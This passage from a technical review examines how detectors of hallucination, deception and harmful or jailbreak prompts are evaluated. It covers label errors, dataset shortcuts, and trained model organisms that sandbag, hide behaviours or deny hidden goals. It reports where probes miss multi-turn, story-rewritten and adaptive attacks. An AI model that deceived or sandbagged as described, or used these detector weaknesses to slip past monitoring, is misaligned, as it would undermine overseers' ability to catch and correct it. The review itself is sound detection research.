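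Errors shared by the labels and the detector can raise or lower the detector's score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that such errors distort the ranking of detectors, and identify answer length as a common cause. Under ROUGE labels, length alone reaches 0.934 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, higher than any real detector. EigenScore correlates with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, perhaps because longer answers have more room to differ from one another. ROUGE labels mark long answers as wrong and EigenScore gives them high scores, so the two agree even when the answers are right. Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, and the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

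Length still has some value under better labels, because the models' wrong answers tend to be longer. With example answers in the prompt and the judge's labels, the average length of the sampled answers scores 0.713 on Mistral, against 0.694 for EigenScore, and 0.721 on Llama, against 0.747. Janiak and colleagues conclude that length can match or beat complex detectors, including semantic entropy. That conclusion is fair for EigenScore but overstated for semantic entropy, which averages 0.732 on Mistral and 0.773 on Llama, above all three of their length measures. Length also depends on the prompt. When Janiak and colleagues asked for detailed answers, length could no longer separate correct answers from incorrect ones, because both had the same average length. In the broader comparison by Santilli and colleagues, with four models and four datasets, length ranked last under model judges.

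A model judge can also make the same errors as a detector. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares several kinds of labeling error, each affecting 15% of labels. Labels from a language model made detectors built on language models look better than they were, while random flips made detectors look worse. Supervised probes also learn from the labels, so a probe trained on ROUGE labels could learn to predict answer length, and testing it on new answers labeled the same way would not reveal the problem.

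### How far to trust a model judge

Janiak and colleagues checked both kinds of label against three people's ratings of 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The precision and recall they report imply that 70 of the answers were hallucinations. The judge and ROUGE each flagged 67 of these, but the judge also flagged 24 of the 130 correct answers, and ROUGE flagged 100. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 between the judge and the human raters and 0.14 between ROUGE and the raters.

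These rates are not typical, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Both methods flagged at least 64 of the same hallucinations, so an appendix is wrong to describe the whole sample as disagreements. The sample is good evidence that ROUGE marks some correct answers as wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often either method errs on ordinary answers.

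Other human ratings also support the use of model judges. Santilli and colleagues collected four ratings for each of 450 answers and found that model judges agreed with them most closely. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared hallucination measures across 37 language models, and evaluation by GPT-4 gave the best overall results.

A judge's labels still depend on the standard in its prompt. The reference "1813" supports the date in the sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* but not the claim that Austen wrote the book. A judge told to flag anything the reference does not support should flag the sentence, while a judge told to flag factual errors should pass it. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven judges on 900 answers with human labels for factual correctness. For most combinations of judge and answering model, switching the prompt from support to factual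 correctness brought the labels closer to the human ones and reduced the excess of false alarms. More capable judges did not always avoid the problem. Support is the right standard for RAGTruth, where the answer is supposed to come from the retrieved passages, but not for trivia questions with one-word references.

Even an accurate judge can make mostly one kind of error. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of probes trained on a judge's labels, GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 TruthfulQA answers. It accepted four of the 873 incorrect answers but rejected 83 of the 980 correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. A probe trained on such labels might learn to recognize hedging. Refusals create a similar problem. Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations, and Llama refused 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions when the prompt included example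 answers. A detector can raise its score on this data by recognizing refusals, even though a model that refuses to answer has not made anything up.

### When a false statement is not a lie

People can check a hallucination label against the facts, but a deception label also requires evidence about the model. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and require that the model knows this in the context where it makes the statement. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on a narrower category, strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They describe several ways a test can mistake other behavior for strategic deception.

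A false statement can be labeled deceptive even if it comes from reflex or roleplay. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice, but the model may only have learned a response to the name, without any aim of misleading her. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who guards documents beneath the White House and has a security breach to hide from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely reassured the president, but also described its own posture and racing pulse, as in a novel. MASK's rule would label this response dishonest, though the model may have treated the prompt as a writing exercise.

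A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, though it nearly always dropped its MASK characters when told it could stop roleplaying. They infer that Gemini may have believed it was Qwen, in which case "I am Qwen" would be a mistake rather than a lie.

To try to avoid these problems, researchers can fine-tune a model to show a particular misbehavior. They then know what this model, called a model organism, does and when, but not necessarily what it believes. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms with publicly available weights and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs that would make their statements lies.

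| Family | Trained behavior | Evidence of a hidden belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | performs poorly unless given a password | none sought |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | performs poorly unless given a password, with other trained behaviors as distractions | none sought |
| AuditBench | has one of 14 hidden behaviors and resists confessing | none sought |
| Taboo | gives hints about a secret word but never says it | the word was absent from training, but a learned pattern could explain the hints |
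| Secret Side Constraint | follows an encoded instruction and denies being able to decode it | the decoded instruction was absent from training, but a learned pattern could explain the behavior |
| Soft-Trigger | performs poorly when the prompt contains certain kinds of phrase | test phrases were new but resembled the training phrases |
| Gender Secret | assumes the user's gender and denies knowing it | answers to indirect questions often fit the assumed gender |

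The evidence is strongest for Gender Secret, but it is mixed. Cooney and colleagues gave these models new questions in which the user's gender mattered only indirectly. An earlier model trained to treat the user as female still treated the user as male 23% of the time.

The survey shows that the builders of these models did not establish the beliefs, but it does not show that the beliefs are absent. However, many of the models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and Cooney and colleagues found that it reports unreliably on itself. Before any such training, it answered yes to four of 22 questions, falsely attributing hidden goals to itself. When asked about four AuditBench behaviors it had never learned, it falsely said it had them 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. A model with so little access to its own objectives may deny having one because it cannot detect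 it.

### Wrong answer keys in a lying test

Some deception labels fail because they count a possible lie as a lie. The Harm Pressure test in Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lie-detection datasets, uses multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. If a model answers a question correctly under several harmless phrasings but incorrectly under a harmful one, the test labels the incorrect answer a lie, because the model may be lying to prevent harm.

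Cooney and colleagues checked the questions with a model trained to answer without refusing. It flagged 20% as having the wrong answer marked correct, 8% as ambiguous and 2% as having no correct answer. Their own spot checks found a similarly high error rate. They then had a model check the answer key for each of the test's samples from Llama 3.3 70B. It flagged the key as wrong for 34% of the samples labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. If every flagged key meant a wrong label, a perfect detector would flag only 66% of the samples labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest, for a balanced accuracy of 0.765. This estimate is pessimistic because the checking model makes mistakes and a wrong key does not always reverse the label. The same method can also produce far fewer label errors. In a separate version of the test that Anthropic researchers made for Claude Sonnet 3.7,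 the check flagged only one label as wrong, and Cooney and colleagues judged that label correct.

Even if the answer key were correct, a wrong answer would not show whether the model was trying to deceive. An early version of the Harm Pressure prompt said that the right answer would help the user make a bioweapon and required a single-letter reply. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately obstructing the user. A model that immediately admits this is probably trying to refuse within the required format rather than to deceive.

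Comparing answers across prompts can also produce false labels, because some answers change at random when the prompt changes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) recorded models' answers to neutral questions, then applied pressure and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. This rule counted random changes toward the user's opinion as lies. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information, about 25% of the labels changed, including 46% in the category where models judged a message differently when told it was their own. The review only partly solves the problem, since GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten examples of flattering agreement but only seven of ten examples of unfaithful reasoning.

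### Proving a belief that the model hides

A convincing test of a deception detector needs a model that believes one thing and says another, and the researchers building the test have to show that the model does this. They can't rely on asking the model, because it may keep lying. They can look for the belief in other contexts, but Smith and colleagues point out that a model's beliefs may change with the context. They can also train the model to hide the belief more thoroughly, which makes the test harder but removes the behavior that would have proved the model holds the belief.

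Cooney and colleagues explain that the argument is circular because showing that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection. A test's builders can include only lies they have already detected by some method, so its results may overstate how well detection works on lies in general.

A partial solution is to check whether the belief affects the model's behavior in ways other than stating it. Cooney and colleagues asked one of their Gender Secret models to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French. It used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente", although it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Their models also write out their reasoning, and Cooney and colleagues discarded any response whose reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief. This gives stronger evidence than the earlier families had, but it favors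 any detector that uses the reasoning as input. Smith and colleagues raise a related objection to labels taken from written reasoning. These labels count deception as honest whenever the model doesn't mention it in its reasoning, so a test built on them can't distinguish a detector of deception from one that only detects talk of deceiving.

When it is unclear whether a model believed what it said, a detector's low score is as hard to interpret as a high one. Suppose half of the "lies" in a test are trained reflexes, which a perfect lie detector would ignore. It would catch 50% of the labeled lies, and with no false alarms its balanced accuracy would be 0.75. A probe that responds to roleplay or to the trained reflex could score higher without detecting any lies. Hopkins and colleagues tested detectors that were fine-tuned language models rather than probes. These reached an AUROC of 0.95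 on the kinds of lie used in training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors may have failed to generalize, or that some of the supposed lies may not have been lies.

How much this matters depends on the detector's purpose. Cooney and colleagues note that a tool meant only to help auditors find harmful behavior can be tested by checking whether the behavior occurred, without proof of what the model believed. A developer using a detector to argue that a model has no hidden goal needs that proof, which the families in the survey do not provide.

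## Harmful-prompt and jailbreak detectors on datasets they were not trained on

Labeling is less of a problem for harmful-prompt detectors, because whether a request is dangerous does not depend on what the model believes. A designer can label every prompt in a published collection of attacks harmful and every prompt in a collection of ordinary requests harmless. But then any difference between the collections also predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with harm.

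### Near-perfect scores and the dataset shortcut

Suppose a designer collects 1,000 office emails as harmless examples and 1,000 role-play prompts, which ask the model to act as a character without rules, as harmful ones. The designer trains a probe on a random 80% of them and tests it on the rest. A probe that has only learned to tell emails from role-play classifies every test example correctly. In use, it passes an email with hidden instructions for an AI assistant and flags a child's request for a story told by a pirate. Its accuracy on prompts like these two is 0%, which the designer could not have learned from the test.

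Near-perfect scores also make detectors hard to compare, a problem called benchmark saturation. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained the same kind of probe on four language models. With random splits, AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999, and the probe on the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, scored slightly higher than the one on Llama-3.1-8B (0.998 against 0.996). On datasets not used in training, the order reversed and the gap widened to about 8 points, with Qwen at 0.829 and Llama at 0.912.

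*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports an F1 score of 99% on WildJailbreak, a jailbreak dataset, for a probe on Llama-3.1-8B. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The method reached only 83% and 84% on two other benchmarks. When Fomin left WildJailbreak out of training, a linear probe on the same model correctly classified 79% of the dataset's prompts. About 90% of those prompts are jailbreaks, so flagging every prompt would have been more accurate.

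### What probes learn from one pair of datasets

In a study published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, Wang and colleagues investigated what harmful-prompt probes learn. They used seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and at most 500 prompts from each dataset. For the usual test, they trained probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset and held back a random fifth of the prompts for testing. The probes were more than 98% accurate.

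They then trained probes on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, together with one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested these probes on three new datasets. Dolly contains only harmless requests, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful ones. The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy, random split | Dolly flagged (harmless) | HarmBench flagged (harmful) | AdvBench flagged (harmful) |
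|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

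Across all seven models, the probes flagged between 0% and 31% of HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of AdvBench, though both datasets contain only harmful prompts. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly. A threshold set too high could explain the low detection rates, but it would not normally produce this reversal.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a detector needs activations to pass the usual test by training naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short word sequences. The classifiers' accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. Wang and colleagues report this comparison only for in-distribution tests. The results show that a detector can pass the usual test on vocabulary alone, but not that the probes relied on the same words.

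Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping the sentence form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 8% to 37% of the cleaned prompts correctly. This almost certainly means that they wrongly flagged the other 63% to 92% as harmful, because the later results in the paper make sense only if "harmless" is the correct answer. However, Wang and colleagues also write that a probe that understands harm should do much worse on the cleaned prompts, which is true only if "harmful" is still the correct answer.

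When GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning the typical phrasing of the harmful datasets. But the probes may instead classify almost any unfamiliar text as harmless, including a paraphrase, since the same kind of probe had classified most of HarmBench as harmless when that dataset was new to it. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts would have helped to separate the two explanations, because probes that still flagged them would have been responding to content as well as phrasing.

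The last test used harmless prompts from the XSTest dataset that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

### How much the choice of training data explains

In the test on new datasets, every probe had only one harmful and one harmless source, which differed in form, so the results may not support Wang and colleagues' claim that superficial learning is "inherent to the probing paradigm". Alpaca consists of instructions, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, as does most of BeaverTailsEval. A probe could separate them by learning that questions are harmful and instructions are harmless. It would then classify an AdvBench prompt like "Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally" as harmless and some of the ordinary questions in Dolly as harmful,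 which is roughly the pattern in the table.

The choice of layer and classifier explains less of the collapse. Most of the tests read only the last layer, but a check on three models found a similar collapse at the middle layer. Replacing the classifier with logistic regression or a small neural network did not improve results on the cleaned prompts. Information about whether a prompt is safe also seems to be present in the models. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly, they classified at least 96% of HarmBench and 99% of AdvBench correctly. The probes had been trained on data that could be classified without that information.

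Training on different data can make a probe rely on more than the words in a prompt. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest itself, which pairs its harmless prompts with harmful ones containing the same alarming words. For example, it pairs killing a Python process with killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt absent from its training data. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93 on four models, and the best classifier given only the text reached 0.73.

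Much of that advantage disappeared on new data. On OR-Bench, a dataset of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, the same probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84, against 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts, but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. At a threshold where they caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, they caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Some of these errors may be mistakes in OR-Bench's labels, which come from the benchmark's own moderation process. Still, Tsatsos partly reproduced the negative result with probes whose training data did not have the original study's most obvious flaw.

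### Leaving out whole datasets

Training on many sources should make any single shortcut less useful. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, document or tool output that an AI agent reads. Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17. Six of these contained only malicious prompts, and five contained only harmless ones.

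Fomin then compared five-fold cross-validation with a leave-one-dataset-out test. Five-fold cross-validation divides all the prompts at random into five parts and uses each part in turn as the test set, so nearly every test prompt has others from its own dataset in the training data. The leave-one-dataset-out test uses 16 datasets for training and the 17th for testing, and repeats this until each dataset has been the test set. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test, which means the chance that a harmless prompt scored above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. AUROC fell by 0.080 for Gemma-3-27B and by 0.154 for Qwen-3.5-4B.

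Six of the datasets have an official test set, so accuracy on each can be compared between detectors trained with and without that dataset. The accuracy figures are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | jailbreaks and injections, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
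| qualifire | jailbreaks and role-play, 60% harmless | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | injections, 63% harmless | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | manipulated context, 70% harmless | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The Enron result closely resembles the toy case. Enron contains only harmless emails, while the other email prompts in the collection come from datasets made up almost entirely of attacks. A probe trained without Enron therefore had hardly any harmless emails in its training data, and it flagged 17% of Enron's emails.

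### What dataset identity has to do with the gap

Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's source dataset from the model's activations. It was 89.1% accurate on the raw activations used by the main probe and 96.6% accurate on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, with each number ideally representing one concept. Fomin compares these figures with a baseline of 5.6%, or one in 18. Both are also far above the roughly 14% accuracy of always naming the largest dataset.

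Being able to identify a dataset does not mean that the probe uses this ability to detect attacks. Fomin therefore introduced a measure called coefficient retention. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and let w_j^(−i) be its weight when dataset i is left out. Then

r_j = the smallest value of w_j^(−i) / w_j over all datasets i

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and its weight falls to 0.1 when one dataset is left out but stays between 1.8 and 2.1 when any other is left out, its retention is 0.1/2.0, or 0.05. Fomin counts features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By this measure, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights are shortcuts for Llama, and 44% are for Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cutoff, and Llama's ranges from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

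Low retention also does not prove that a feature is spurious. A feature that correctly recognizes attempts to extract a password would lose much of its weight if the only dataset of such attempts were removed. When two features carry similar information, removing a dataset can shift weight from one to the other without changing what the probe detects. Removing all 14 of Llama's shortcut features changed the mean AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap.

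Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the types of attack, and training the detector so that the dataset cannot be predicted from its internal features. They changed overall leave-one-dataset-out performance by between -1.75 and +0.7 points. The largest loss came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset, which raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of email injections but lowered it by 34 points on a set of tool injections. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack.

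More complex probes do not reliably catch more jailbreaks. *Before the Last Token* (2026) studied probes that read only a prompt's final token. Widening the probe from 64 to 1,024 units raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 72% to 78% for Llama but lowered it from 64% to 56% for OLMo3.

### Does pooling exaggerate the gap?

AUROC compares malicious prompts with harmless ones, so it cannot be computed on a dataset that contains only one kind. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all 17 held-out datasets and computed a single AUROC. But the scores come from 17 separately trained probes and may not share a scale.

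Pooling scores from different probes can widen the gap between the two tests even if every probe ranks its own prompts well. Suppose one probe gives a harmless prompt 0.1 and a malicious one 0.3, while another gives a harmless prompt 0.4 and a malicious one 0.9. Each probe ranks its own pair correctly, but after pooling, the malicious prompt at 0.3 scores below the harmless one at 0.4. One of the four comparisons therefore fails, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. Cross-validation hardly has this problem, because its five probes are trained on nearly the same mixture of data.

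Two of Fomin's results suggest that pooling affects the AUROC here. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets, although it also depends on the share of malicious prompts in each dataset. For the probe on sparse-autoencoder features, the mean AUROC within the mixed datasets was 0.867, compared with 0.838 for the pooled scores. These two figures come from slightly different settings and cover different datasets, so the three-point difference is only weak evidence. In the later paper *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) warn that such offsets affect their absolute AUROCs, and they base their conclusions on differences between methods.

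Pooling cannot explain the whole gap, because some of the accuracy figures for single datasets, which each come from one probe, fall by 15 to 25 points. On BIPIA, a dataset of injections in emails, code and tables, a single probe's AUROC within the dataset was only 0.655. Performance does drop, but the 8.4-point figure does not precisely measure how much ranking ability the probe loses.

Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in how people test and compare detectors. The code and datasets are public, so others can check the result. The closest replication so far, *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), comes from the same company and used 29 datasets and five probe designs. AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, and accuracy from above 99% to between 77% and 81%.

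AUROC can also overstate how well a detector would work in use on new datasets. David and Fomin report that a probe on Gemma-4-12B reached an AUROC of 0.96 on WildJailbreak, which was absent from its training data, but caught only 8% of the jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. On Llama, they raised the mean AUROC by almost 4 points by adding a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the message. The gain was about the same when the instruction called the classes "A" and "B", so it did not come from naming the actual categories. Naming them did, however, raise the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

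### Why the drop is smaller than in the first study

The fall from 0.996 to 0.912 is much smaller than the fall from 99% to nearly zero, partly because the studies use different measures. The first figures are AUROC, which does not depend on a choice of threshold, while Wang and colleagues report the share of harmful prompts caught at one threshold. The next table gives the share caught for both studies, using the last layer of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B.

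| Study | Training data | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Fomin | all datasets except the one tested | 42.8% | 90.8% |

On HarmBench, much of the contrast disappears. Fomin's probe also misses more than half of the prompts, even with 16 other datasets in training.

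Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the training data. When Fomin left out either AdvBench or HarmBench, the other stayed in the training set. Both contain direct harmful requests and produce similar activations. When Fomin left out both at once, overall accuracy on the two fell from 71% to 45%. That is still somewhat higher than in the first study, perhaps because the other datasets contain harmless and harmful prompts in many forms, which makes the difference between questions and instructions less useful as a shortcut. The choice of token also matters, since reading a later token raised Fomin's result on HarmBench from 43% to 65%.

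Wang and colleagues show how badly a probe can fail when it is trained on one narrow pair of datasets. Fomin's test is closer to what a careful designer would do, and its results are better but still far below the near-perfect scores of the usual test.

### Comparison with text-based guard models

Failing on new datasets would count less against probes if the alternatives failed too. Fomin compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe with Llama-3.1-8B itself, prompted to act as a judge, and with two guard models, which are language models trained to flag dangerous text. The guard models were PromptGuard 2, a small model for jailbreaks and injections, and LlamaGuard 3, a larger one for harmful content. The table gives the share of attacks caught. For each comparison, Fomin used a probe that was not trained on the dataset being tested and set its threshold to match the other detector's false positive rate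 on harmless datasets.

| False positive rate | Detector | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections in emails, code and tables | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | PromptGuard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| 0.4% | Probe | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| 3.0% | LlamaGuard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| 3.0% | Probe | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| 4.4% | Llama as judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
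| 4.4% | Probe | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

Fomin states in the summary that the probe beats LlamaGuard, PromptGuard and the judge on hidden injections at matched false positive rates. The figures support this for LlamaGuard and the judge, but at the strict setting PromptGuard catches 37% of these injections and the probe only 21%. At that setting, the probe beats PromptGuard only on direct harmful requests.

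The comparison partly reflects what each detector was built for. LlamaGuard was trained to detect harmful conversations, and it is by far the best at finding direct harmful requests. The probe was trained on 16 other datasets in the same collection, including other injections. The judge's results also depend on its prompt. In a separate test of four prompts, it caught between 11% and 93% of injections, with false positive rates from 0.5% to 19%. With the best usable prompt, it caught 46% at a false positive rate of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68% at about the same rate. Neither guard model could process the tool descriptions in one agent dataset, where the probe caught 88% at a 3% false positive rate.

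The probe is a competitive detector with broad coverage, even on new datasets. It is not good enough to be used alone, because it misses about 40% of the injections even at a false positive rate of 3%.

### Probes in production

Google and Anthropic have both published work on probes for live systems, and both combine the probes with a language model that checks uncertain cases. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. All their test sets differ in some way from the training data. For example, they trained most of their probes on short prompts but also tested them on attacks buried in prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

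A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of these long attacks, because a few high scores barely change the average of a very long text. For example, if 50 tokens of an attack score 8 each and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1 each, the average is −0.9995, almost the same as for the code alone. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score. It missed 3% of the long attacks and reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 70% to 2%.

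The selected probe still did poorly on other shifts, missing 26% of attacks that develop over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests, missed 14% and 21% of these attacks, but it flagged 14% of legitimate cybersecurity questions, while the probe flagged 7%. On an overall error measure that penalizes false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily, the probe scored 2.6% and Flash 2.0%. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Sending the least certain 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues report that these findings informed the probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

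A detector that does well on fixed attacks can still fail against attackers who adapt. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that uses a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check every conversation for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the conversation, and the system uses a weighted sum of the two scores to decide whether to flag it for refusal. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. In roughly 1,700 hours of attempts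 to break the system, testers found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight target questions.

These results are for the combination, and the probe alone would do worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did. In an earlier experiment on recorded jailbreaks, they also used the test set to choose the weights for combining the two scores, though equal weights worked almost as well.

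The evidence that the probe made the system more robust is weak. The previous version, which used two language-model classifiers and no probe, had five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, while the version with the probe had one in 198,000. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The saving in computation is much clearer, since the new version needs about an eighth as much. The first stage can send one conversation in 18 for a second check without refusing any of them, so a probe can be useful there even with a false positive rate that would be unacceptable if it worked alone.

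## Choosing layers, tokens and score direction on the test data

Even a test on new datasets gives an inflated score if the designer uses its labels to choose the detector's settings. A probe has many settings: the layer, which tokens to read, whether to average over them, the penalty on large weights, the random seed, and sometimes whether a high or a low score signals misbehavior. With 32 layers, three token rules, five penalties, three seeds and two directions, there are 2,880 possible versions. Each version's test score contains some sampling error. A designer who reports the best score will tend to pick a version whose score was raised by that error, and the gain won't carry over to new data.

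### How much the best score gains by luck

The gain depends on the sampling error of AUROC, which Hanley and McNeil approximated in a widely used formula from 1982. For a detector with true AUROC A, tested on m bad cases and n good ones, the standard error is

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn) )

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

Q₁ approximates the chance that two random bad cases both score above the same good case, and Q₂ the chance that one bad case scores above two good cases. The formula includes them because the mn pairs are not independent, since a single honest reply with an unusually high score puts many pairs in the wrong order.

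For example, a deception probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 might be tested on 40 deceptive and 17 honest replies. Q₁ is then 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853, so the part in square brackets is 0.09 + 39 × 0.0082 + 16 × 0.0426, or about 1.09. Dividing by 680 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.04.

Suppose that 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.90 and that their errors are independent. The highest of 32 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard errors above the mean, so the best layer would appear to score about 0.98. (This is slightly too high, because AUROC can't exceed 1.) The inflation is smaller for real layers because their errors are correlated. Each layer only adds to the output of the one before, and all of them are tested on the same replies. If the errors of every pair of layers have correlation r, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r).

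| Deceptive and honest replies | Standard error | Gain, independent layers | Gain, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 17 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.026 |
| 400 and 170 | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| 4,000 and 1,700 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.003 |

The correlation of 0.9 is illustrative, but neighboring layers do score alike. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the three best layers of each model differed by less than 0.015 in partial correlation, the paper's measure of probe quality. Nine of 12 models still scored lower on separate test data than on the data used to choose the layer, as expected after selection. The average gap, regardless of direction, was 4.3% of the score.

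### Choosing settings on other data

Designers can avoid this inflation by choosing every setting without the test labels. A designer with plenty of data can set aside a validation set for this purpose, but nested cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled replies. The designer holds out 200, runs ordinary cross-validation on the other 800 to find the best layer, refits the probe at that layer on all 800, and tests it once on the 200. Repeating this with each fifth held out in turn gives five test scores to average. The five rounds may choose different layers, so the average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the layer search, rather than how well any one layer works. This takes hundreds of fits, but fitting a linear probe on stored activations takes little compute.

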